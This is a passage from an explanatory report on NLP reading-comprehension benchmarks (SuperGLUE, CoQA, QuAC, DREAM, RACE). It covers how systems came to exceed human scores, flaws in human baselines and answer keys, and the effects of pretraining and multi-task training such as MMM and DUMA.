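| CB | Whether a speaker is committed to a claim | 79.7 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 97.4 |
| COPA | Which event is the likelier cause or effect | 70.6 | 94.8 | 96.8 | 100.0 |
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | 71.6 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense twice | 69.5 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| WSC | Whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 64.3 | 93.8 | 95.9 | 100.0 |
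| **Average** | | **69.0** | **89.3** | **89.9** | **89.8** |

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that beating the average human score did not mean beating humans on every task. DeBERTa scored below humans on five of the eight tasks. Its leads on the three reading tasks total 13.3 points and its deficits on the other five total 12.6, so its average across all eight is less than 0.1 points above the human average. Most of the 13.3 points come from MultiRC, and without that task DeBERTa would have averaged 1.2 points below humans.

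A lead of this size could easily be due to chance. WSC has only 146 questions, so one more correct answer raises the average by almost 0.1 points. The human BoolQ score comes from 100 questions and has a standard error of about three points, which alone makes the human average uncertain by 0.4 points.

Systems passed people on reading a paragraph before they did on working out what a pronoun refers to, perhaps partly because the reading tasks had more training data. ReCoRD has about 101,000 training examples and BoolQ 9,427, compared with 554 for WSC, 400 for COPA and 250 for CB. People also scored lower on the reading tasks than on most of the others, so the systems had a lower score to beat.

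In the 2023 leaderboard scores that Declerck and colleagues reproduce, the best systems had also passed the human scores on CB and RTE. On COPA and WSC, they were within two points of the human score of 100. On WiC, the highest score among the top five systems was 77.7, below the human score of 80.

### The dispute over "superhuman" scores

Declerck and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to people, partly because people answered only a sample of most of the tests, such as 500 of the 3,000 examples for RTE and 300 of the 1,400 for WiC. They count MultiRC among the three tasks on which people answered the whole test, but a note in Wang and colleagues' results indicates that the human MultiRC score also comes from a subset. The objection to sampling is weaker than it looks, because a random sample makes the human score less precise but doesn't lower it.

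They also object that human scores were calculated differently from task to task. The WiC score is an average of individual scores, which ranged from 79% to 82%, while most other tasks use a majority vote. A vote might well have raised the human score on WiC, but people already outscored the models on that task.

Pay could matter more. ReCoRD's workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour, which Declerck and colleagues suggest may help explain the systems' lead. They could find no pay rate for MultiRC, where people scored worst. The explanation is untested, since nobody gave better-paid workers the same questions. BoolQ's workers received $23.75 an hour and voted in panels of five, and the systems outscored them too.

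The strongest objection is that SuperGLUE's answer keys contain errors. One BoolQ question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gives the answer as "true". In MultiRC, one question has the candidate answers "Mass of the object" and "The object's mass", and the key marks the first as right and the second as wrong. Another question is how old an art collector was when he died. The article gives his age as 81, but the key marks "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as right and "81" and "80" as wrong.

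A careful reader loses points on questions like these, while a fine-tuned system may have learned some of the patterns in the answer key. These errors could affect the comparison with people because DeBERTa's lead over the human score depended on MultiRC. Raising the human score on that task by less than one point would have put the single DeBERTa model behind people, and raising it by about four points would have put the ensemble behind too. Still, Declerck and colleagues picked their examples by hand and don't estimate how common such errors are. The test answers are secret, so the examples presumably come from the training or development questions.

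They do report a small experiment on WiC. At a conference in Copenhagen, 25 participants judged whether a word had the same meaning in two contexts, for six pairs from the dataset. The majority disagreed with the dataset's answer key on three of the six. For example, 17 people thought that "fall" means different things in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", while seven agreed with the key that the meaning is the same. Six pairs are enough to show that such cases exist, but too few to estimate how common they are.

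All of this affects whether and when systems passed people much more than whether the systems improved. DeBERTa scored about 21 points higher than BERT on the same test with the same answer key. If well-paid, well-trained readers had averaged 94, no system would have passed people by January 2021, but the gain would still be about 21 points.

Errors in the answer key could also inflate that rise, if the newer systems were better at learning them. COPA and WSC make this unlikely as a general explanation. On both tasks, the human panel agreed with the key on every question it answered, so there can't be many errors to learn. Yet the systems' gains on these tasks were among the largest, from 70.6% to 96.8% on COPA and from 64.3% to 95.9% on WSC. The systems did improve at both tasks, though the scores alone can't show how they arrived at their answers.

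Declerck and colleagues find no real evidence that language models are superhuman, but they add that nobody can claim the opposite either without properly run comparisons.

### What a sound benchmark needs

By 2021, Samuel Bowman, who worked on GLUE, SuperGLUE and the GLUE human estimate, was similarly critical of these tests. In VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*, he credited the January 2021 results to real innovations in machine learning, but saw no reason to think SuperGLUE could detect much further progress. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, describe all eight SuperGLUE tasks as effectively saturated. They also defend a limited use for human scores. Nobody can measure a task's true ceiling, they argue, but once systems exceed a serious estimate of human performance,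 there is little reason to expect much room for higher scores.

They propose four criteria for a benchmark and believe that no existing test of broad language understanding meets them all.

The first is validity. If one system clearly outscores another, it should actually be better at the task. This requires questions that cover the full range of relevant language and offer no shortcuts. *SuperGLUE* described its purpose more broadly, in terms of general-purpose language understanding, and *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) criticises that framing.

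The second criterion is reliable answers. Bowman and Dahl separate careless mistakes and unclear instructions from legitimate disagreement, such as over whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies that Ed ate a sandwich. Most Americans would probably say no, but some people have seriously argued for yes. Such questions give systems an advantage over human readers. If 60% of readers would say no and the answer key records the majority view, one reader's honest answer matches the key 60% of the time, and the majority vote of five readers matches it about 68% of the time. A system that has learned to predict the most common answer can match it every time without understanding the sentence any better. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that about 20% of the examples in several inference datasets are significantly ambiguous. They recommend either removing such questions or having systems predict how the answers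 divide.

The third is statistical power, which means having enough questions to detect the differences that matter. A few thousand questions are typically enough to tell 80% accuracy from 81%. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% also removes one in twenty of the remaining errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many questions. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 inference questions with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, even with optimistic assumptions about how fast the workers are.

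A benchmark should not reward social bias. SuperGLUE includes a separate test of whether changing a pronoun's gender changes a system's answer, and anyone who submits a system has to run it. But most papers reporting SuperGLUE results leave out the score from this test.

Bowman and Dahl reject the popular practice of making tests harder by keeping only the questions that a particular model gets wrong. On such a test, a new system can rank higher by making different mistakes from that model rather than fewer, because the questions that would reveal its new mistakes are gone. The filter can also remove whole areas of language that the older model handled well. SuperGLUE's developers had used a milder version when they dropped entire tasks on which BERT did well.

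## CoQA and QuAC: two sets of conversational questions compared

In SQuAD and SuperGLUE, a reader can understand each question without seeing the others. In August 2018, two groups released datasets in which most questions depend on an earlier part of a conversation. CoQA came from Stanford, and QuAC from the Allen Institute for AI and three universities. One early system design scored 21 points below people on both datasets. Seven months after the release, a system passed the human score on CoQA, but in August 2022 the best system on QuAC was still almost five points below the human score.

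### Showing or hiding the passage

*CoQA* and *QuAC* both paired crowdworkers, one to ask questions about a text and one to answer them. In *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018), both workers saw the passage. In *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018), only the answerer saw it, a section of a Wikipedia article, while the questioner had the section's title and the article's opening paragraph.

One CoQA passage is about Jessica, who is turning 80 and expects a visit from her granddaughter, her daughter and her daughter's husband. The questioner asks who had a birthday, how old she would be and whether she planned to have visitors, then "How many?" and "Who?" The last question can't be understood without the earlier ones, but its answer is just three names, which the questioner can already see in the passage.

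In one QuAC dialogue, the questioner asks about a hidden section on the origin and history of Daffy Duck. After learning which cartoon Daffy first appeared in, the questioner asks whether he was the star, learns that he was barely more than a bit player, and next asks who the star was. The answer isn't in the section. Later the questioner asks why Daffy was given a lisp, hears the "official" story, and asks if there is an unofficial one. The questioner is trying to find something out, and some of the questions have long answers or none.

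| | CoQA | QuAC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 127,000 | 98,407 |
| Conversations | about 8,000 | 13,594 |
| Texts | Stories, literature, school exams, news, Wikipedia, Reddit, science | Wikipedia sections about people |
| Average answer length in words | 2.7 | 14.6 |
| Questions that ask for more than a simple fact | 38% | 54% |
| "Anything else?" questions | 3% | 11% |
| Unanswerable questions | 1% | 20% |
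| Human F1 | 88.8% | 81.1% |
| Best system at release (F1) | 65.4% | 60.1% |

More than a third of CoQA's questions ask for more than a simple fact, according to the shares of question types in *Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021). The usual contrast between CoQA and QuAC is therefore too sharp. *Conversational Machine Comprehension* (2020), a literature review, draws this contrast by describing CoQA's questions as factoid and QuAC's as open-ended.

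Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, examined 50 texts from each dataset and found that 35% of QuAC's questions changed the topic, compared with 22% of CoQA's. CoQA's questions covered 63% of the sentences in the passage, while QuAC's covered 28%.

Hiding the passage probably caused much of this, but the two datasets differ in other ways. QuAC's answerers had to copy a stretch of text, and they could tell the questioner whether a topic was worth pursuing. CoQA's answerers highlighted a stretch and then edited it into a natural reply. This editing puts systems that only copy text at a small disadvantage. Yatskar calculated that a system that always copied the best stretch, and got the yes/no and unanswerable questions right, could reach 97.8% F1 on CoQA.

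People answer short CoQA questions much more accurately when they can see the earlier conversation. Reddy and colleagues gave participants 300 CoQA questions of one or two words. The participants scored 19.9% F1 with no earlier turns, 79.8% with one earlier question and answer, and 86.4% with the whole conversation.

### Scoring people and systems alike

On SQuAD, systems had one more reference answer to match than people did. CoQA and QuAC both correct this by scoring systems and people the same way. If a question has four answers, the scoring program leaves out one at a time, takes the best F1 against the other three, and averages the four results.

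After each question, CoQA's extra answerers saw the original answer, then tried to guess the original answer to the next question. This raised human F1 by 5.4 points in a pilot. The feedback kept their answers consistent with the original conversation, but it also gave them practice at matching one person's style.

Choi and colleagues dropped every QuAC question on which human F1 was below 40%, about a tenth of the total, because many of these were of poor quality. People scored 74.7% on the full test set and 81.1% on the reduced set. The leaderboard scores systems on the reduced set, so the matching human score is 81.1%. Comparing leaderboard scores with 74.7% would wrongly suggest that systems had passed people.

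### Two leaderboards

The best score on Stanford NLP's official *CoQA* leaderboard rose from 65.1% in August 2018 to 75.0% in October and 82.8% in early January 2019, by which time teams were using BERT. On 29 March 2019, an ensemble from Microsoft reached 89.4%, 0.6 points above the human score. Gradient Flow's *An intuitive overview of recent advances in automated reading comprehension, Part II* puts the time from CoQA's publication to that result at seven months and eight days.

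Microsoft's *Machine Reading Systems Are Becoming More Conversational* describes the method as two-stage multi-task training. The network first trained on several related tasks together and then on CoQA, with language modelling as a side task in both stages to reduce overfitting. A single network from the same team scored 87.8%, just below the human score. The first single network to exceed the human score was a RoBERTa system from Zhuiyi Technology, which scored 90.4% in September 2019.

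These scores include Reddit and science texts, which were absent from the training set. The best system at release scored 7.4 points lower on them than on the kinds of text in the training set. Microsoft's ensemble dropped only 1.9 points, about the same as people. SQuAD systems had dropped far more than people when tested on Reddit text, perhaps because they were trained only on Wikipedia, while CoQA's training set covers five kinds of text.

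An undated copy of QuAC's official site lists 30 entries, none above the human score. The best score rose from 60.1% in August 2018 to 74.4% in December 2019, then by only 1.9 points in the next 32 months. The last entry, an ensemble from Ant Group dated 24 August 2022, has the highest score, 76.3%.

One obstacle was length. *RoR* (Zhao, Bao and colleagues, 2021) reports that a QuAC text with its conversation averages 707 word pieces, while many pretrained models could read only 512 at once. The RoR system read the text in overlapping parts, joined the most promising passages into a shorter text and read that again. It took first place with 74.9%, only 0.3 points above the same laboratory's previous entry, so length was probably not the main problem.

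QuAC also measures how often a system's F1 on a question at least equals the human average. The Ant Group system reached that average on 73.6% of questions, and on every question in 17.9% of conversations. The leaderboard lists human performance as 100% on both measures by definition, but an individual person would fall below the human average on some questions.

### Why no system passed people on QuAC

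The eight systems that appear on both leaderboards are good evidence that enough strong teams tried QuAC, even though it had fewer entries than CoQA (30 against 44). The table shows six of these systems, with the difference from the human score in brackets.

| System | CoQA F1 | QuAC F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF++ | 67.8 (−21.0) | 60.1 (−21.0) |
| FlowQA | 75.0 (−13.8) | 64.1 (−17.0) |
| BERT with two earlier turns | 78.7 (−10.1) | 64.9 (−16.2) |
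| ConvBERT | 86.8 (−2.0) | 68.0 (−13.1) |
| XLNet + Augmentation | 89.0 (+0.2) | 71.2 (−9.9) |
| TR-MT (ensemble) | 90.2 (+1.4) | 74.4 (−6.7) |

Teams may have tuned each version separately, and the BiDAF++ versions used different numbers of earlier turns. Still, two systems that scored above humans on CoQA scored well below them on QuAC. The gap between models and humans was initially the same on both tests, but better pretrained models closed it much faster on CoQA.

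Unanswerable questions are a more plausible cause, since QuAC has many and CoQA has almost none. Having many of them doesn't by itself keep systems below the human score, since systems passed it on Stanford's SQuAD 2.0, where about half the questions have no answer. But Yatskar found that the two sets' unanswerable questions differ in kind, with 71% of QuAC's asking for something the text could easily have mentioned, compared with 16% of SQuAD 2.0's.

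*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) reports F1 for four QuAC systems with and without the unanswerable questions. The best, Kim and colleagues' ExCorD, scored 67.7% on all questions and 66.4% on the answerable ones. Two others also scored slightly lower on the answerable questions, so the unanswerable ones did not directly lower these systems' averages.

They can do so indirectly, though, because a system that has learned to abstain will sometimes abstain on answerable questions. ExCorD abstained on 28.3% of all questions, and only 57.9% of those were unanswerable. It therefore gave no answer to about 15% of the answerable questions and scored zero on them. Without separate human scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, it's unclear how much of the gap this explains.

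Open-ended questions cause a different problem, since a good answer can score badly if it resembles none of the reference answers. Li and colleagues had crowdworkers hold new conversations with the four systems and judge the answers. Other workers then checked the judgements, because the first group tended to accept any answer of the right type, such as a date for a "when" question. The workers accepted 81% to 88% of the answers, while the same systems scored 63% to 68% F1 on the benchmark.

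The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because one measures accuracy and the other word overlap, and because the new conversations had more easy questions, such as "What else is interesting?", which almost any answer would satisfy. But even on answerable questions alone, the workers accepted 76% to 85% of answers, so QuAC's F1 almost certainly understates how often these systems gave a good answer.

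Open-ended questions don't explain why people scored higher than systems, since two people who choose different good answers also lose points. Choi and colleagues found that people agreed most on short answers, while their best 2018 system did worse on short answers than on long ones. The gap should have been widest on long answers if open-ended questions were its main cause.

QuAC's filter removes questions on which people scored badly, which necessarily raises the human average and makes it harder to beat. Noise in the human answers would normally make it easier to beat. Including the removed questions lowers human F1 by 6.4 points, but lowers the best 2018 system's F1 by only 2.3. If these questions make up a tenth of the test, people scored about 17% on them and the system about 37%.

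If the Ant Group system also scored 37% on the dropped questions, its F1 on the full test would be about 72.4%, compared with 74.7% for people. The gap would shrink from 4.8 points to 2.3. The system would need about 60% on the dropped questions to match the human score. So the filter could account for half of the remaining gap, but probably not all of it.

Changes of topic may explain some of the rest. Choi and colleagues found that both people and systems did worse when an answer was far from the previous one in the text, but the systems' scores fell much more. QuAC's questioners changed topic more often than CoQA's, presumably because they couldn't see the text. This evidence also comes from 2018 systems, and later ones may have handled topic changes better.

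The evidence rules out a shortage of entrants as the main explanation, but it doesn't show how much unanswerable questions, open-ended questions and changes of topic each contribute. All three become more common when the questioner can't see the text. To measure each effect, researchers would need human and system scores for each type of question, with judges marking both sets of answers.

### Correct answers to the earlier questions

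Both benchmarks give the system the correct answers to all earlier questions, even those it got wrong. In a real conversation, it would have to continue from its own mistakes. When Li and colleagues gave the four systems their own earlier answers instead, ExCorD's F1 fell from 67.7% to 61.2% and GraphFlow's from 64.9% to 49.6%.

This drop partly overstates the systems' weakness because the questions are fixed in advance. If a system wrongly abstains when asked for a band's first song, the "it" in the next question, "How did it fare?", no longer refers to anything. Li and colleagues found that 23% of the questions put to ExCorD became invalid in this way.

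The live conversations avoid the problem because people choose each question after seeing the system's last answer. In these conversations, 82.6% of a plain BERT system's answers were accepted, compared with 81.0% of GraphFlow's, although GraphFlow had scored higher on the benchmark.

### After the last entry

The last entry on the CoQA leaderboard was on 6 May 2020, and the top score of 90.7% had not risen since September 2019. The four best entries were within half a point of each other and above the human score, so the test was probably close to saturation. QuAC's entries stopped while the best system was still below the human score. Its top score had risen by only a few tenths of a point a year for much of the period before that, which looks more like stagnation than saturation, although nobody knows QuAC's true ceiling.

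Neither leaderboard shows what later models can do. Both test sets are secret, and teams have to submit the model itself, which may not suit companies that offer their models only as an online service.

HyperAI's *Question Answering On Coqa* lists 85% F1 for GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model from 2020, which was given 32 examples in its prompt but was not fine-tuned on CoQA. That is higher than BERT's 81.1% in the same list, but below the human score. LLM Reference's *QuAC* lists 42.9% for a 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's general-purpose model, which was given no examples. That is well below the scores of the fine-tuned systems of 2018.

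The missing examples may explain much of Llama 2's low score. Yatskar's fine-tuned system scored 60.6% on QuAC's development questions, but the same design scored only 31.2% when trained on CoQA instead. Training on CoQA first and then on QuAC raised the score to 63.3%. The CoQA training evidently helped, but the system still had to learn what a QuAC answer looks like.

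## DREAM: pretraining and multi-task training on dialogue exams

In DREAM, a system reads a conversation and answers exam questions about what the speakers said or meant, whereas in CoQA and QuAC the conversation consists of questions and answers about a text. When Sun and colleagues released DREAM in February 2019, their best system answered 59.5% of the test questions correctly, while two human annotators averaged 95.5%. Systems on the leaderboard reached 88.9% by October 2019 but only 92.6% by June 2022, the date of the last entry. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, passed the human score in 2023.

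Most of the early rise in scores came from better pretrained language models. Teams also trained their systems on other datasets, mainly RACE, a much larger set of questions from similar exams. Several papers measured the effects of these changes separately, allowing estimates of how much each contributed.

### Exam questions about everyday conversations

Sun and colleagues took DREAM's questions from public websites with past and practice English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 22. Some of these exams test listening, like those used for MuTual, but in DREAM models get the dialogue as text. Where a question had more than three options, they removed wrong options at random until three were left. They then split the dialogues at random into sets with 6,116 questions for training, 2,040 for development and 2,041 for testing.

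The average dialogue has two speakers, fewer than five turns and 86 words. The language is simple, and the proofreading tool Grammarly rated a sample as suitable for a ten-year-old. The questions are harder than this suggests because speakers leave a lot unsaid.

In one dialogue, a woman tells her friend Mike that tomorrow is Christmas Day, and Mike says his birthday is in two days. One question is about the date of his birthday, and the options are 25, 26 and 27 December. The reader has to know that Christmas Day is 25 December, work out that today is the 24th, and add two days to get the 26th. A reader who counts from Christmas Day instead of today gets the 27th.

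Another question asks how Mike will travel to his wife's parents. He says they had planned to take the train, but his wife wants to go to the airport straight after work. The correct answer is by plane, but the dialogue contains the word "train" and not "plane", so a system that looks for shared words will get the question wrong. Sun and colleagues found that 54.5% of the development questions had at least one wrong option whose wording was closer to the dialogue than the correct option's.

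Two annotators sorted a quarter of the development and test questions by what answering them requires. About 85% needed information from more than one sentence, 34% needed commonsense knowledge and 4% needed arithmetic. The question about Mike's birthday needs all three.

### The human score and the ceiling

The human score of 95.5% and the ceiling of 98.6% come from the same quarter of the test set, about 510 questions. The ceiling means that about seven of these questions were flawed, so the annotators must have lost at least three percentage points on valid questions.

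On the annotated development questions, the human average was 93.9% and the ceiling 98.7%. The two sets of questions come from the same exams, so the 1.6-point difference between the human scores suggests how imprecise they are. The two scores average 94.7%. Both are based on two annotators, and the students the exams were written for might do much worse.

### Counting words and pretraining

Sun and colleagues started with methods that use no pretrained language model. A rule that picks the option sharing the most words with the dialogue scored 42.0% on the test set, where random guessing scored 33.4%. A second rule, which also considers how close the option's words are to the question's words in the dialogue, scored 44.6%. Three neural networks designed for other reading tests scored between 39.8% and 45.5%, so the best of them beat the second rule by only 0.9 percentage points.

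GPT, which OpenAI had pretrained in 2018 to predict the next word in thousands of books, brought the first clear improvement, scoring 55.5% after fine-tuning on DREAM. Sun and colleagues then raised the score to 57.4% by marking each word in the network's input to show whether the person named in the question had said it. Their best result, 59.5%, came from a vote between three of these networks and a set of decision trees that used word overlap and a database of commonsense facts.

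The vote helped because the two kinds of system were good at different questions. On the annotated development questions, the decision trees correctly answered 68.1% of those that required matching a single sentence, compared with 57.0% for the pretrained network. On questions about the dialogue as a whole, such as its topic, the trees scored 47.1% and the network 73.6%.

To measure the effect of pretraining, Sun and colleagues also trained the network on DREAM from random starting parameters. Its development score fell from 57.6% with pretraining to 36.2% without it. Random guessing scored 32.8% on these questions and the word-counting rule scored 41.7%, so the network had learned very little from 6,116 examples.

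This drop of 21.4 points shows how much the network depended on pretraining, but it overstates pretraining's advantage over other methods, because a network of this kind is a poor choice for so little data unless it is pretrained. In early 2019, pretraining's advantage over the best neural alternative was about ten points. GPT without the speaker signal scored 55.9%, and the best of the three older networks scored 45.6% on the same questions.

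### The leaderboard from 2019 to 2022

The table shows the successive best scores on the leaderboard that Sun and colleagues maintain. BERT-base is the smaller version of BERT, and ALBERT is a variant that uses the same parameters in every layer. MMM, DUMA and HRCA+ are methods that other teams added to a pretrained network.

| Date | System | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2019 | GPT and decision trees (ensemble) | 59.5 |
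| 23 April 2019 | BERT-base | 63.2 |
| 25 April 2019 | BERT-large | 66.8 |
| 21 July 2019 | XLNet-large | 72.0 |
| 1 October 2019 | RoBERTa-large + MMM | 88.9 |
| 5 February 2020 | ALBERT-xxlarge + DUMA | 90.4 |
| 26 February 2020 | ALBERT-xxlarge + DUMA + multi-task training | 91.8 |
| 20 June 2022 | ALBERT-xxlarge + HRCA+ + multi-task training | 92.6 |
| | *Two annotators* | *95.5* |
| | *Ceiling* | *98.6* |

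The largest jump, 16.9 points, came between July and October 2019, when RoBERTa with MMM overtook an XLNet entry from a secondary school in Singapore. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2019) also report in *MMM* that RoBERTa-large scored 85.0% without their method. Switching from XLNet to RoBERTa therefore accounts for 13.0 points of the jump and MMM for the other 3.9.

It would be easy to conclude that RoBERTa was a far better reader than XLNet. Their scores on RACE suggest otherwise.

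### RACE: similar exams, many more questions

*RACE* uses English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. It has 97,687 four-option questions on 27,933 passages. The passages are written texts, such as news and stories, and on average are almost four times as long as DREAM's dialogues. The two datasets are otherwise very similar. About 87% of RACE's correct answers do not appear word for word in the passage, compared with 84% for DREAM, and the average answer has 5.3 words in both.

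The next table compares pretrained networks without MMM or similar additions on the two tests. The RACE scores come from the results for published systems listed by Jin and colleagues and in *DUMA* (Zhu, Zhao and Li, 2020).

| Pretrained network | RACE | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 59.0 | 55.5 |
| BERT-large | 72.0 | 66.8 |
| XLNet-large | 81.8 | 72.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 86.5 | 88.5 |

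RoBERTa is 13 points ahead of XLNet on DREAM but only 1.4 points ahead on RACE. The most likely reason is that XLNet did not learn well from DREAM's small training set, at least with the settings behind that entry. Jin and colleagues saw a similar problem with BERT-large, which made no progress in its first several passes through the training data unless it had gone through their first stage of extra training. The apparent leap in reading ability in autumn 2019 may therefore be partly due to more successful fine-tuning, and a better XLNet run in July could have made the October jump much smaller.

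XLNet beat RACE's human score of 73.3% by 8.5 points but scored 23.5 points below the human annotators on DREAM. The networks' scores also differ between the two tests, but most of this contrast comes from the difference in human scores. RACE's human score is from crowdworkers who may not have read every passage carefully, while DREAM's is from two annotators who studied the questions closely enough to classify them.

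RACE's ceiling of 94.5% is a better target. An ensemble of Megatron-BERT, a version of BERT with 3.9 billion parameters, reached 90.9%. *Transfer Learning Enhanced Single-choice Decision for Multi-choice Question Answering* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports 91.4% for an ensemble based on ALBERT. Some of the remaining errors are hard to blame on the system. One question asks why the number of penguins in South Africa is growing faster than before an oil leak. According to the answer key, people treated the penguins well, and the system was marked wrong for answering that people helped them.

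General-purpose models can also do well on RACE without fine-tuning. *Rethinking Generative Large Language Model Evaluation for Semantic Comprehension* (2024) reports 88.4% for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. But the score falls to 79.2% when each question is asked with the options in several orders and the model gets a point only if it is right every time. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the score falls from 62.6% to 28.8%, so many of its correct answers evidently depended on the position of the correct option.

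### MMM: inference first, then two exams together

MMM stands for multi-stage, multi-task learning for multiple-choice reading. In the first stage, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained network on two large inference datasets, MultiNLI and SNLI, to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

In the second stage, the model was trained jointly on RACE and DREAM. The chance of drawing a batch from either dataset was proportional to its size, so about one batch in fifteen came from DREAM. The two datasets shared the whole network, including the final layer that scores the answers. They could share that layer even though RACE questions have four options and DREAM questions have three, because the network scores one option at a time.

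Jin and colleagues made two smaller changes as well. They replaced the usual final layer with one that starts from a summary of the dialogue and updates it over several passes through the question and option. They also spelled out the speaker labels "M" and "W" as "man" and "woman", as in the questions. Sun and colleagues had tried this with their own systems and seen no benefit.

Jin and colleagues tested which parts of a system based on BERT-base mattered by removing them one at a time and measuring the system's accuracy on the development set.

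| Version | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base with all of MMM | 72.6 | |
| Without joint training on RACE | 68.5 | 4.1 |
| Without the inference stage | 69.5 | 3.1 |
| Without the new final layer | 71.2 | 1.4 |
| Without full speaker labels | 71.4 | 1.2 |
| BERT-base alone | 63.2 | 9.4 |

The two training stages contributed the most. The four separate losses add up to 9.8 points, close to the total of 9.4, so each part seems to help in a different way.

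These figures don't show how much each part of MMM contributed to RoBERTa's 3.9-point gain, since Jin and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with RoBERTa. On the test set, MMM added 9.0 points to BERT-base and 9.1 to BERT-large. RoBERTa gained less, but it also had fewer errors left to correct. MMM removed about a quarter of the errors for both RoBERTa and BERT-base, lowering RoBERTa's error rate from 15.0% to 11.1% and BERT-base's from 36.8% to 27.8%.

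### Which extra data helped

More labelled data alone was not enough. In other experiments, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on one type of dataset and then on DREAM. The scores are again for the development set.

| First dataset | DREAM accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.2 |
| Yelp reviews (positive or negative) | 62.5 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 62.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 64.0 |
| Six answer-extraction datasets combined | 61.2 |
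| Pairs of sentences with similar meaning | 64.2 |
| MultiNLI | 67.0 |
| MultiNLI and SNLI | 68.4 |
| RACE | 70.2 |

The six extraction datasets were the largest question-answering collection in the comparison and gave the worst result. A system trained on them learns to find its answer in the text, but most correct answers in DREAM are worded differently from the dialogue.

DREAM requires something closer to inference, because the correct option is usually the one that follows from the dialogue. In one conversation, a woman tells a forgetful classmate, "You'll forget your head if you're not careful." The question is what she thinks of him. The answer, that he is too careless, follows from her remark but matches no phrase in the dialogue.

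Jin and colleagues also compared ways of combining the datasets. Training on RACE and then DREAM gave 70.2%, and training on both together gave 70.7%. Adding the inference data to the joint training gave 70.5%, and putting it in a separate first stage gave 71.2%. With 2,040 questions, each score has a standard error of about one point, so these results don't show that one way is better. But the version with a separate inference stage also scored highest on two other small reading tests, which gives it some further support. Training on RACE and then the target dataset again scored lowest.

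### Correct answers without addition

To test whether their best system, RoBERTa with MMM, had become better at reasoning, Jin and colleagues gave it 150 development questions that BERT-base had answered incorrectly. It answered correctly 94.3% of those whose answer was a phrase in the dialogue and 60.0% of those that needed commonsense knowledge. Surprisingly, it also got 14 of the 19 arithmetic questions right (73.7%).

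They then made small changes to some of the arithmetic questions that the system had answered correctly. In one dialogue, a woman rents a car for 78 dollars a day and adds insurance for 8 dollars. The system correctly chose 86 dollars as the total. When the insurance cost 7 dollars and the options were 71, 78 and 85, it chose 71. In another version, the woman declined the insurance because it was too expensive, and the system chose 70 dollars instead of 78.

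Jin and colleagues found the system very fragile to such changes and concluded that it could not really do arithmetic. They don't report how many questions they altered or how often the system failed, so we can't tell how large the problem is. But a reader who had added 78 and 8 could also add 78 and 7. The system must have found the original answer, which was scored as correct, in some other way, perhaps from patterns in the options.

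### DUMA and joint training with RACE

By early 2020, ALBERT-xxlarge, the largest version of ALBERT, scored 88.5% on DREAM without added components. Zhu and colleagues added two layers of a component called DUMA between the pretrained network and the final scoring layer. DUMA is meant to imitate a person who rereads the passage with the question in mind, and then the options with the passage in mind.

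ALBERT first reads the dialogue, question and option as one sequence and produces a list of numbers, called a vector, for each word. DUMA separates these into a matrix D for the dialogue and a matrix Q for the question and option, with one row per word. Leaving out some learned adjustments, it then calculates

softmax(D Qᵀ / √d) Q

where d is the length of the vectors. The product D Qᵀ contains a similarity score for every pair of a dialogue word and a question or option word. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range, and the softmax function turns each row into weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by Q then describes each dialogue word as a weighted average of the question and option words most relevant to it. A second calculation exchanges D and Q. DUMA averages each result over its words and passes both averages to the scoring layer.

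Zhu and colleagues report a median score of 90.5% on DREAM over five runs with DUMA added to ALBERT, two points above ALBERT alone. Their other experiments show that such gains depend heavily on the pretrained network. An older add-on, DCMN, had raised BERT-large's score on RACE by 4.8 points and XLNet's by 2.7, but it lowered ALBERT's by 0.9. The size of the pretrained network mattered far more than any of these components. The smallest ALBERT they tested scored 64.4% on DREAM, 24 points below the largest.

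Wan (2020), in *Multi-task Learning with Multi-head Attention for Multi-choice Reading Comprehension*, rebuilt ALBERT with DUMA and trained it on DREAM and RACE together, as in MMM's second stage. Wan's version scored 88.6% when trained on DREAM alone and 91.8% with joint training.

The true benefit of joint training is probably smaller. Wan had to guess some of DUMA's settings and used one layer instead of two. The resulting score of 88.6% is 1.8 points below the leaderboard score of 90.4% and hardly better than ALBERT without DUMA. Joint training beat the leaderboard score by only 1.4 points, and in Wan's own comparison it gained 1.2 points on the development set. Wan also ran the joint training only once, while the score for DREAM alone comes from the best of three runs, chosen on the development set. That choice favours the version without RACE, but one run of the joint version isn't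 enough to tell how much its score varies by chance.

Later results also suggest that multi-task training adds one to two points. Zhang and Yamana's HRCA+, another component added to ALBERT, scored 91.6% on the leaderboard and 92.6% with multi-task training.

Every leaderboard entry from February 2020 onwards uses ALBERT-xxlarge, and the teams changed other parts of their systems instead. Earlier gains had come mostly from new pretrained networks, so keeping the same network may be the main reason the best score rose by only 0.8 points between February 2020 and June 2022. On 2,041 questions, that is about 16 more correct answers, which could easily be chance.

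### Why a small dataset gains from a large one

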